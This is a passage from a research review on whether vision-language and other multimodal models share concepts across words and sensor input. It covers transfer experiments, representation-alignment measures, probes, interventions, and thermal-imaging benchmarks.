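Everyday questions give slightly more encouraging results. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining something, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or which way the opening of a 7 faces after it turns 45 degrees. Seven graduate students served as the human baseline and were right 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four language models and the VLMs built on them.

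| Language model → VLM | All questions | Visual questions | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the VLMs have no clear advantage. The average gain is small, at 2.3 percentage points, but all four VLMs improved on the visual questions, by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the other senses. This pattern is consistent with weak transfer from pictures, but also with a little extra training on text about visible things.

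Text can raise these scores much more than pictures did. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini further training on some of their written questions, its accuracy on the rest rose from 58% to 79%, although similar training did not significantly help the Qwen2 models. The apparent benefit of vision also depends on the baseline. Qwen2-VL-7B had been trained to follow instructions, but the Qwen2-7B in the table had not. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2-7B scored 47.8%, and using it as the baseline would double the apparent benefit of vision to 3.2 points.

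*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports much larger gains from comparing Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them. Over seven sets of written questions, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 77.5% for the smaller pair and from 78.8% to 85.5% for the larger. The gap was widest for questions with many concrete words, such as "apple", rather than abstract ones, such as "justice". The larger vision model's ratings of word concreteness were also closer to people's.

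Roy and colleagues attribute this to visual grounding, but according to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company left the language model's weights unchanged when it trained the parts that take in images, so that the new models could replace the old ones without handling text differently. The added layers do nothing when there is no image. If the weights had stayed the same throughout, both models in each pair should have given the same answers to written questions.

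The models in this comparison probably had different weights, since Roy and colleagues also found that the models distributed attention over written text differently. Meta describes several later rounds of training that taught the vision models to give better answers, but does not specify whether these rounds changed the language model. If they did, they could have made the vision models better at multiple-choice questions in general. That would not so easily explain why concrete questions benefited most, although Roy and colleagues note that concrete and abstract words may also differ in how often they occur in the training data. The comparison is weak evidence for transfer from pictures to words until someone repeats it with models whose training is fully known.

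### From words to pictures

The evidence for transfer in the other direction is much better. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues connected an image encoder that had never trained on text to a small Qwen3 language model. They trained only the connector, using questions about whether a picture contained a crow, a koala or one of about 1,200 other specific things. In the strictest version, no training example identified a picture as showing a bird, an animal or any other broad category.

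The finished model nevertheless detected birds in new pictures more accurately than chance. When the researchers used a language model with random weights instead, it learned to recognise crows and koalas but did little better than chance on the broad categories. The knowledge that crows are birds must therefore have come from text.

The researchers shuffled the names of objects to test whether the language model follows a simple rule that if a picture shows a crow, it shows a bird. In one version, they trained the connector to call kayaks "crow" and hummus "cardinal", for example, so that the pictures with birds' names had nothing in common. Performance on the broad categories fell to chance. When they shuffled names only within each category, so that penguins became crows and eagles became cardinals, the model did about as well as with the correct names.

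The rule alone would have worked equally well in both versions. Visual similarity between the members of a category seems to be what matters. Similar pictures produce similar encoder vectors, and the connector probably maps these to nearby points in the language model's space. If most of the pictures in one region have birds' names, the language model can treat the whole region as birds. Across the 53 broad categories, too, the model did better on those whose members looked more alike, but how well the language model knew the category from text made no detectable difference.

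This kind of transfer does not require the names to be right. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped names between the categories in each of five pairs. Birds, for example, got the names of school supplies and vice versa, so the expected answer for a picture of a school supply was now that it showed a bird. Across all the swapped categories, the model scored 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the correct names and about 35 for chance. The difference between swapped and correct names was not significant, although the experiment was small enough to have missed a real one. The model had applied its knowledge from text to the wrong pictures. Successful transfer therefore shows that an input connects with what the model already knows, but researchers still have to test whether it connects with the right part.

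Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues also wanted to test spatial relations by training a model on "below" and asking it about "above". They gave up because their models could not learn to recognise "below". The positive result therefore covers only one kind of knowledge, and that kind suits an encoder that groups pictures by appearance.

### Comparisons with brain activity

Some researchers check whether words that produce similar brain activity in people also have similar vectors in a model, and whether visual training makes the match closer. The results conflict. *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (Bavaresco and Fernández, 2025) used brain scans of people reading 320 single nouns and found that text-only models matched the scans better than comparable models with visual training, even for concrete nouns.

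Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared models with brain scans of people reading words in sentences. Two older vision-language models matched the scans better than the text-only model BERT did, although one of them, VisualBERT, had done worse than BERT on the single nouns. They suggest that people may draw less on visual knowledge when they read a word by itself. The more modern design, which connects an encoder to a large language model, brought no significant improvement in either of the two models tested. All the matches were weak, with correlations of 0.10 or less for whole sentences, so these comparisons do little to settle the question.

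### Why knowledge crosses more easily in one direction

Both results make sense given what training rewards. Once a connector has learned to map a picture of a crow to roughly the right place in the language model's space, the language model can apply whatever it has learned from text about crows and birds, without any change to its weights.

For knowledge from pictures to carry over to text, training has to change how the language model processes text. Ordinary visual training does little to encourage this, because the picture is there whenever a question requires it, and the model can attend to the picture instead of inferring what it would show. Self-distillation trained the student without the picture to reach the internal state that the picture would produce, and the student then did better on the written task.

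Knowledge must also exist in one part of a model before it can transfer to another. In *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, Boppana, Yun and colleagues trained small image encoders on coloured shapes but held back certain colours, shapes and sizes. They introduced these later, under invented names, when they connected the encoder to a language model. The combined model identified the features of the new shapes much less accurately than those of the familiar ones, even though its final training included both. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the new shapes came only with full descriptions, while the familiar ones also came with separate questions about colour, shape and size. But the result fits the idea that a connector is better at linking what the encoder and language model have each already learned than at creating knowledge that neither has.

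A model that fails to improve on written tasks may still have a shared concept. Suppose the language model with the thermal camera already has an internal state for temperature, and the connector learns to update that state from thermal pictures. If the team kept the language model fixed, its written answers about heat would not change. Yet the word "hot" and a thermal picture of a stove would both act on the same state, as the working sense of a grounded concept requires. Transfer from pictures to words is a more demanding test, because it requires the new input to have taught the model something about heat that it had not learned from text.

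To find that out, the team would have to train the language model itself, which introduces two confounds with opposite effects. The captions are text about hot and cold things, so the model might improve because of the words rather than the pictures. Further training can also damage a model's existing knowledge, which could hide a real benefit from the pictures. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues cite research in which visual training lowered scores on tests of language understanding and common sense.

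The team could deal with both by training a second copy of the model on the same captions for the same length of time, but with the thermal pictures shuffled so that they no longer match the captions. This copy would read the same words and suffer much the same damage. If the copy trained on matching pictures then did better on written questions, such as which parts of a pan stay cool enough to touch, the advantage would have to come from the match between pictures and words. The questions should also be ones that the captions don't answer and that the original model often gets wrong.

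## Finding what the model represents inside and whether it uses it

The first three checks compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they cannot show whether a thermal picture and the word "hot" act on one internal state for temperature or on two unrelated states that affect the answer in the same way. The fourth check is to look for a shared state directly, which researchers can do if they can read the model's vectors. Comparing how two models arrange the same things provides the weakest evidence. Probes provide better evidence, and altering an internal state to see whether the answers change is better still. The most demanding method is to teach the model a new task from a few examples and see how it handles cases the examples don't cover.

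### Comparing neighbours

Researchers cannot compare the vectors of two models number by number, because the vectors often differ in length and their numbers do not correspond. They can compare which things each model places close together. For a set of pictures with captions, they list the k nearest pictures to each picture i according to a vision model, N_V(i), and the k nearest captions to its caption according to a language model, N_L(i). The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between the two lists:

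score = average over i of |N_V(i) ∩ N_L(i)| / k

Here is an invented example with five pairs and k = 1.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Teapot | Teapot | Yes |
| Teapot | Kettle | Kettle | Yes |
| Milk jug | Teapot | Fridge | No |
| Stove | Fridge | Kettle | No |
| Fridge | Stove | Milk jug | No |

Two of the five nearest neighbours match, so the score is 0.4. The vision model puts the stove near the fridge because both are large boxes, while the language model puts it near the kettle because both captions mention heating. Neighbours picked at random would score 0.25 on average, since each item has four possible neighbours. Published tests typically use 10 neighbours among 1,024 pairs, which gives a chance score of about 0.01.

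### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and captions are both shadows of the same events, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure.

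Part of their argument is mathematical. They imagine a world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information. Certain contrastive learners then end up with vectors whose similarity, apart from a constant, is

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This is high when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. Events occur together equally often whether a camera or a writer records them, so the two learners arrive at the same similarities. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that this may limit convergence. They note that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour.

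"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models about which Wikipedia image-caption pairs were similar to each other. The highest agreement score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether this reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement. If the hypothesis is right, a language model could acquire some visual grounding without seeing a picture, and the main benefit of adding pictures might be faster learning. A thermal camera would then add much less than it seems to.

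### Large-scale tests of convergence

Some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures rise when vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so models with more layers have more chances to get a high score by chance.

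Their control is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, search all the layers again, and repeat this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. Before the correction, a measure of overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was, and afterwards 0.45. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models therefore increasingly agreed about which things are close together, but not about how far apart things are. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video, although only the larger video models showed a clear trend.

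Models may also agree about neighbours partly because the test set is small. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore enlarged the set to 15 million. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might pick one in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. The agreement score for the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so the larger set alone does not explain the fall. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest 10, the score hardly changed. Smaller tests with video and sound gave similar results.

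Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. However, the two kinds of model may share more detail than the study's nearest-neighbour comparisons suggest. The researchers also compared how models ranked the distances between pictures in a set of labelled photographs. Within a single category, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 51 to 58% over the whole set.

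Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer aligned better with vision as they improved at reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) reports that this depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and general knowledge was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after a model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. These tests again used 10 neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so they support convergence on broad categories and do not contradict the results from the larger sets.

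Herbst and colleagues also found that separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on the better captions, higher than CLIP, whose two encoders learned to match pictures with captions. Unlike CLIP, the separately trained models cannot find the right caption for a photograph until someone builds a connection between them. The score therefore does not show whether two models are connected.

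### Asking a language model to see

Prompts can also change the geometry of a model's representations. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3-32B, a language model trained only on text, and asked it to imagine either seeing or hearing what each caption described. The model wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors over that text. Asking it to imagine seeing brought the vectors' neighbours closer to those of a vision model and further from those of an audio model. Asking it to imagine hearing did the opposite.

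One caption read "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction to see, the model wrote about the dish's origin, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other plates of food.

Wang and colleagues ran two controls. Agreement fell both when they removed sensory words from the model's text and when they added ten random visual words to the captions, so the model needed details that suited the scene. But the instruction had no such benefit when the researchers used the vectors from the caption alone, before the model had written anything. The simplest explanation is that the model wrote down what it knew about how the dish looks, and that descriptions of similar-looking things have similar vectors. This is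 real knowledge about appearance, and it slightly raised a smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on questions about captioned pictures, from 64.8% to 67.1%, but it is not evidence that either model perceived anything.

### Why similar structure does not settle what a state is about

Suppose future models scored a perfect 1 even on millions of pairs. Many philosophers would still deny that this showed what their states represent, because matching structures are easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's theory of perception in 1928. Applied to models, the argument is:

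1. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members so that relations in one correspond to relations in the other.
2. If we may choose the pairing and the relations freely, any two collections of the same size have the same structure.
3. A model's states therefore share a structure with countless collections of things.
4. So having the same structure as something is not enough to make the states about that thing.

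For example, if five states in a model form a line, they match five temperatures from coldest to hottest. They also match five sounds from quietest to loudest and five mugs from cheapest to most expensive.

Defenders of the geometric tests can reply that people matched the captions to the pictures before anyone measured the vectors, and that shuffling the captions shows how much agreement would arise by chance. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but two problems remain.

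The pairing does not show which property produced the match. If hotter surfaces are also brighter in every thermal picture, a state that follows temperature and one that follows brightness arrange the pictures identically. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A state that dogs usually cause may also respond to the light reflected from a dog, or to a horse in poor light. The correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents "dog" and is wrong when a horse causes it, or represents "dog or horse in poor light" and is correct.

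The neighbour score also doesn't measure direction. If a vision model arranged surfaces from cold to hot and a language model arranged their descriptions from hot to cold, every item would have the same neighbours in both. The score would be 1 even if a connector then linked pictures of hot stoves to the word "cold". The connector trained on swapped names made this kind of mistake when it applied knowledge about birds to school supplies.

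Landau and Keren suggest examining how the rest of the system uses a state and how the state contributes to success or failure. This fits accounts that tie reference to function. It is also practical advice, because researchers who want to learn more than geometry can show have to find out what information a particular state carries and what happens when it changes.

### Probes and the Othello board

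Probes are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states. The best-known probe results come from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which listed moves but never showed the board. Probes could still read from the network's states which squares were empty, black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe worked well if it classified each square's piece as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers described the property wrongly.

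A successful probe may have learned to compute a property that the model doesn't represent. One common control is to run the probe on a network with random weights, as in the experiment with shapes written as code. Another is to train it on arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. A probe that learns these labels equally well could learn almost any property, whether or not the model represents it.

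Neither control would be enough for the thermal camera. The picture contains information about temperature before it reaches the model, so a probe on the encoder's output will probably succeed even if the language model doesn't use that information. The team would also need pictures in which brightness doesn't track temperature, to find out which of the two the probe detects.

### Structure that a model encodes but cannot use

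A probe's most common false positive is information that the model represents but doesn't use in its answers. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such a state inert in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. To test for inert states, they assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave a language model a long sequence of these words, produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares.

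As the sequence grew, the model's vectors came to reflect the grid. Lepori and colleagues measured this with

E = Σ‖h_i − h_j‖² over neighbouring squares / Σ‖h_i − h_j‖² over all pairs

where h_i is the model's average vector for the word on square i. E falls when words on neighbouring squares get similar vectors.

The four open models tested usually continued the sequence with a valid word when the sequence appeared in the model's own reply. They did much worse when it appeared in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Their vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases, so the difference did not come from a failure to encode the grid.

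In a harder task, the prompt also gave examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two squares below it. The open models reached about 40% accuracy on a grid of 16 squares and did worse on a larger one. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some of them exceeded 75%, so those models could often learn the rule itself. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better.

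The structure may have been missing where the model needed it, rather than present and unused. The vectors for the same words reflected the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the sequence. The grid was also new to the model, and a concept learned over months of training may be much easier to use. Still, a probe on the vectors from the sequence would have found the grid, and someone relying on that probe would have wrongly expected the model to solve the task.

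### Changing the state

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the state and keeping the input the same. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that predicts Othello moves. They altered its states so that a probe decoded a different board, and the predicted moves shifted towards those that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using information about the board, at least to predict legal moves.

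In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that connect words to a scene. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults talking with young children that included the transcribers' notes about what was happening. Every word had two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so "book" in a note and "book" in speech were initially as unrelated to the model as "book" and "horse".

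The researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. For 100 nouns, they compared the surprisal of the spoken word after a note that mentioned the same thing and after a note that mentioned something else:

gain = surprisal(spoken "book" after a note about a toy) − surprisal(spoken "book" after a note about a book)

The gain grew during training in transformers, the usual design for language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. It hardly grew in the LSTM, an older design that compresses all earlier input into a fixed-size state.

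Early in training, the gain was largest for nouns whose two tokens had often appeared close together. Later, this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing. Wu and colleagues infer that the models had learned more than co-occurrence. A simpler possibility is that by then the models had seen even the rarer pairs often enough to learn them, so frequency no longer made much difference.

Wu and colleagues then searched for the circuit responsible. Transformers move information between tokens with components called attention heads. The researchers looked for aggregate heads, which carry information from the token in the note to the position just before the spoken word. In a 12-layer transformer, these were mostly around layers 7 and 8. Late in training, switching them off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers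 gave 4.76. Other heads, called gather heads, collect information into the token in the note, but switching these off did not raise surprisal.

The random heads are an essential control because damaging any part of a network may worsen its predictions. The control is imperfect because Wu and colleagues chose the aggregate heads partly by how strongly each head affects the prediction error, so these heads were more likely to matter than random ones. But they chose the gather heads with a similar measure, and removing those did no harm, so the selection method cannot fully explain the result.

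In this experiment, the scene consisted of words that people had written, so the network was linking one vocabulary to another, as a bilingual dictionary does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to what other researchers call symbol binding. They therefore repeated the test with dialogues about photographs, using an image encoder that had never trained on text. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. They also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA, but did not test the effect of switching them off.

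This is good evidence that these small models used the picture to predict the word, and it shows roughly where they did so. It does not show whether they had a grounded concept or only a correlation, since a model that had only linked bright patches to the word "hot" would also need heads to carry information from the patch to the word. Switching off a component shows that the model depends on it, but reveals little about what the component represents.

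A more informative experiment would replace a state instead of removing it. The team with the thermal camera could record the model's state while it processes "the stove is at 200 °C", then insert that state while the model processes a thermal picture of a cold stove. If words and pictures share a state for temperature, the model should warn about burns, predict that oil will smoke and advise against putting a plastic bowl on the stove. Its answers about the stove's colour and position should stay the same. The team should also insert states from sentences about other things, because inserting a state from any other input may disrupt the network. If only the model's use of the word "hot" changed, the inserted state would probably represent that word.

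### What a model assumes when it learns something new

An intervention tests whether a model uses a state in tasks it can already do. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether the model also relies on that state when it learns a new task. A few examples never determine the answers to all other cases, so any learner has to fill the gaps with assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. If a model has learned that the world consists of certain states, it should assume that situations in the same state get the same answer.

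Let φ(x) be the true state behind an input x, such as the Othello board that results from a list of moves. The inductive bias probe then works as follows:

1. Invent a rule by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take a fresh copy of the model and train it on a small dataset D of inputs labelled by that rule.
3. Record the trained copy's prediction m_D(x) for inputs it has not seen.
4. Repeat this with many random rules, and check which inputs tend to get the same prediction.

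There are two scores, one for respecting states and one for distinguishing them:

R = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-score = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Vafa and colleagues rescale the R-score and D-score so that an uninformative model would get 0 and a perfect one would get 1. A model that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-score but a poor D-score, because it ignored the differences between states. Since the labels are random, the model cannot succeed by recalling anything it learned about them earlier.

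When states and answers are continuous, predictions will rarely be identical, so the researchers measure how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of the average over D of loss( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) )

Here h is a simple function that converts one prediction into the other. They calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true states. If the model makes the same assumptions as the oracle, the two values should agree for every pair of inputs.

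### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). In Newton's mechanics, each planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of those quantities.

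The copies did not generalise according to the state. They often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. Retraining on simpler two-body systems gave much the same result.

The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is

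F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers applied the same procedure to an oracle that received the true state, it recovered the correct law every time, so the search method was not to blame.

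The Othello results are even more surprising, given what probes and interventions had found. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not taught the model to use the board as the basis for new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the board, the models often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. They seem to have kept mainly what they needed to predict the next move. That fits the earlier interventions, which tested only the effect on predicted moves.

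### Objections to the inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to specify in advance which states they are looking for. A low score shows that the model does not generalise according to those states, but the model may have learned another accurate description of the same world. The test also changes the weights of the copy it trains, so a poor result could mean that the short training failed to use a state the model already represented. This matters less to developers who plan to adapt the model in the same way, because they would face the same failure. Among the types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested on Othello, those with better scores were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as which player has more pieces.

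The failure on orbits may also have had a more specific cause. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained model and attributed the failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the token vectors for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones, and the model never fully learned how the bins were arranged. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this poorly would have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

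Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that the models learned to recover from small errors. What these models represented depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The first model was more like Kepler's account, which describes the shapes of orbits, and the second was more like Newton's, which explains them with forces. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not have favoured Newton's account.

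This result does more to explain the original failure than to refute it. Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes, which showed that the force was present in the model but not that the model would use it in a new task. They also kept the strength of the sun's gravity the same in every system, which made the problem easier. Still, their results show that a transformer may fail to find a particular state because of how it receives the data, which matters for any new sensor. For example, an encoder that turns similar temperatures into unrelated vectors could prevent a language model from learning a usable temperature scale, however many pictures it is given.

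### A made-up word for the thermal camera

The team could adapt the inductive bias probe to test whether the model's knowledge of temperature is shared between text and pictures. The team could teach the model a made-up word, "vusk", using only written examples that each give a surface's temperature and whether it is vusk, and then ask the model which surfaces in new thermal pictures are vusk.

If the word applied to everything above 60 °C, the model could treat "vusk" as a synonym for "hot" and use its existing link between bright patches and that word. The team should therefore choose a rule that no ordinary word captures. For example, "vusk" could apply only between 40 and 55 °C and between 90 and 110 °C. The team should repeat the test with many such rules, use pictures that show the same temperature at different brightness levels, and provide the information needed to read the scale.

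The model could not pass the test just by linking bright patches to "hot", but it might pass by converting each patch into a number of degrees and applying the rule to that number. If written reports and thermal pictures both update the number, and the model uses it to follow a rule it has only just learned, the number already does much of what the working sense of a grounded concept requires.

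## Unfamiliar sensors and sensors reached through tools

Most results so far come from photographs, which are a poor test of a new signal because the web contains billions of them with captions. A model can learn how people describe photographs without learning much about what a camera measures. Sensors such as thermal cameras are a harder case because people have rarely described their output in words. Sensors reached through tools are also a harder case because the model chooses what to measure.

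### Questions about heat

Thermal cameras, depth sensors and X-ray machines all produce pictures, but a bright patch may indicate heat in a thermal image, nearness in a depth image and density in an X-ray. An early benchmark, *SPARK* (2024), therefore tested separately whether VLMs could identify what such pictures showed and whether they could reason about what the sensor had measured. Most of the 10 models had trouble with the reasoning. *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (2024) attributes such failures partly to a shortage of good sensor data, which leaves models relying on patterns learned from ordinary photographs.

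Developers cannot easily fill this gap with captions written by a language model. According to *T-CLIP* (2026), standard language models describe colours and textures that thermal pictures do not show, and do not mention heat. A VLM trained on such captions would learn to treat a thermal picture as an oddly coloured photograph.

A benchmark of thermal pictures may also require little knowledge of heat. *IF-Bench* (2025) includes questions about which area has the highest thermal activity, but also about what type of environment a picture shows, which a model can often work out from shapes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, gave the benchmark's 680 questions to 11 models, then replaced each infrared picture with a computer-generated version that looked like an ordinary photograph. Average accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.0%. A good overall score is therefore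 weak evidence that a model can read heat. The result doesn't show that the models ignored heat in the original pictures, because the new versions kept the shapes and perhaps some of the differences in brightness.

Huang and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, and two other models judged the explanations. About 37% of the correct answers lacked an adequately grounded explanation. This probably overstates the problem, since the rate was 49% for questions about the scene, where heat may be irrelevant, and only 13 to 16% for the two kinds of question about heat itself. Explanations are also weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues fixed the answers and had models rewrite the explanations. The share of correct answers with adequate explanations rose from about 88% to 94%, even though the new explanations could not have influenced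 the answers.

### Reading a temperature

Asking for a number is more direct. In *ThermEval*, Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 VLMs with about 55,000 questions. For the questions about temperature, they photographed 35 people with a thermal camera and recorded the temperature at every pixel. The models got a coloured picture with a colour bar showing which colour stands for which temperature. Most recent models could read the numbers at the ends of the bar without error, but they also had to match the colours in the picture to the bar.

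| Model | Average error at a marked point | Average error for a body part | Which of two people has the warmer body part |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 3 (38B) | 3.6 °C | 1.5 °C | 48% correct |
| Qwen2.5-VL (small) | 2.9 °C | 2.1 °C | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (small) after training on these tasks | 1.6 °C | 1.0 °C | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 °C | 1.5 °C | 74% |
| People | 2.7 °C | 2.0 °C | 84% |

A model can estimate a forehead's temperature well without using the picture, because skin temperatures do not vary much. ChartGemma, a small chart-reading model, was off by an average of 13.7 °C when the question gave a point's coordinates, but by only 2.3 °C when it named a body part. Two other models sometimes answered 37 °C whatever the picture showed. Gemini 3 Pro's results are more convincing because it was also accurate at randomly chosen points, where knowing typical body temperatures helps less.

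The best models can therefore read temperatures from a thermal picture, while weaker ones often rely on what they know about bodies. But a person can also read a chart of an unfamiliar quantity by matching a colour to a scale, which is close to the reading account of sensory substitution. Reading the temperature this way does not show that the model connects the number to anything else it knows about heat.

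The dependence check needs two changes to detect such a connection. First, researchers should keep the picture the same and change the numbers on its colour bar. If the scale runs from 60 to 80 °C instead of 20 to 40 °C, the estimate should rise by 40 °C, and the model should start warning about burns. Second, they should recolour the picture and the bar together, which should leave the estimate unchanged.

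Shrivastava and colleagues recoloured pictures only to test whether models still recognised them as thermal. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 63–68% to 29–44%, while several recent models remained nearly perfect. But BLIP-2, which tended to call every picture thermal, also scored 93% and 98% on the recoloured pictures. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises thermal pictures by more than their colours.

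The test of weighting also needs pictures that are sharp but misleading, like those from the cold store. Polished metal, for example, gives off little thermal radiation and reflects the warmth of its surroundings, so a thermal camera can give a badly wrong temperature for a shiny pan. A model that has learned this from text should rely less on the picture for a polished pan than for a cast-iron one. This would also test transfer from words to the sensor, and thermal imaging is especially useful for that because people have written a great deal about heat but captioned few thermal pictures. When Shrivastava and colleagues added an explanation of thermal imaging to the prompt, a Qwen model became much better at recognising thermal pictures (71% to 96% on one set), but its temperature estimates improved on some tasks and became worse on others.

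### What further training changes

Training on thermal images improves scores. *IRGPT* (2025) describes a model that was trained on a large collection of infrared images and text and achieved the best results on nine tasks, including recognising and locating objects. Good results on such tasks show that a model can cope with the unusual appearance of infrared images, but not necessarily that it treats them as measurements.

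Shrivastava and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on temperature questions and roughly halved its errors. The training and test pictures came from the same 35-person collection, so the model could also have improved by learning which temperatures were typical of those people.

Their most informative experiment helps separate these explanations. They raised or lowered the temperature of the forehead, chest or nose in a picture by up to 3 °C and changed nothing else, including the scale. A model that read the temperature should be about equally accurate at every shift. Before the extra training, the average error was 5.15 °C when the region was 3 °C cooler and 1.86 °C when it was 3 °C warmer, because the model tended to guess too high. After the training, the errors were 3.00 °C and 2.28 °C, and they were smaller for smaller shifts.

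Shrivastava and colleagues interpret the later pattern as a more consistent response to temperature. But errors that grow with the shift in both directions are what one would expect from a model that keeps answering close to the original temperature. Suppose the original temperature is t and the model gives the same answer, a, to both altered pictures. Then its two errors must add up to at least 6 °C:

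|a − (t − 3)| + |a − (t + 3)| ≥ 6

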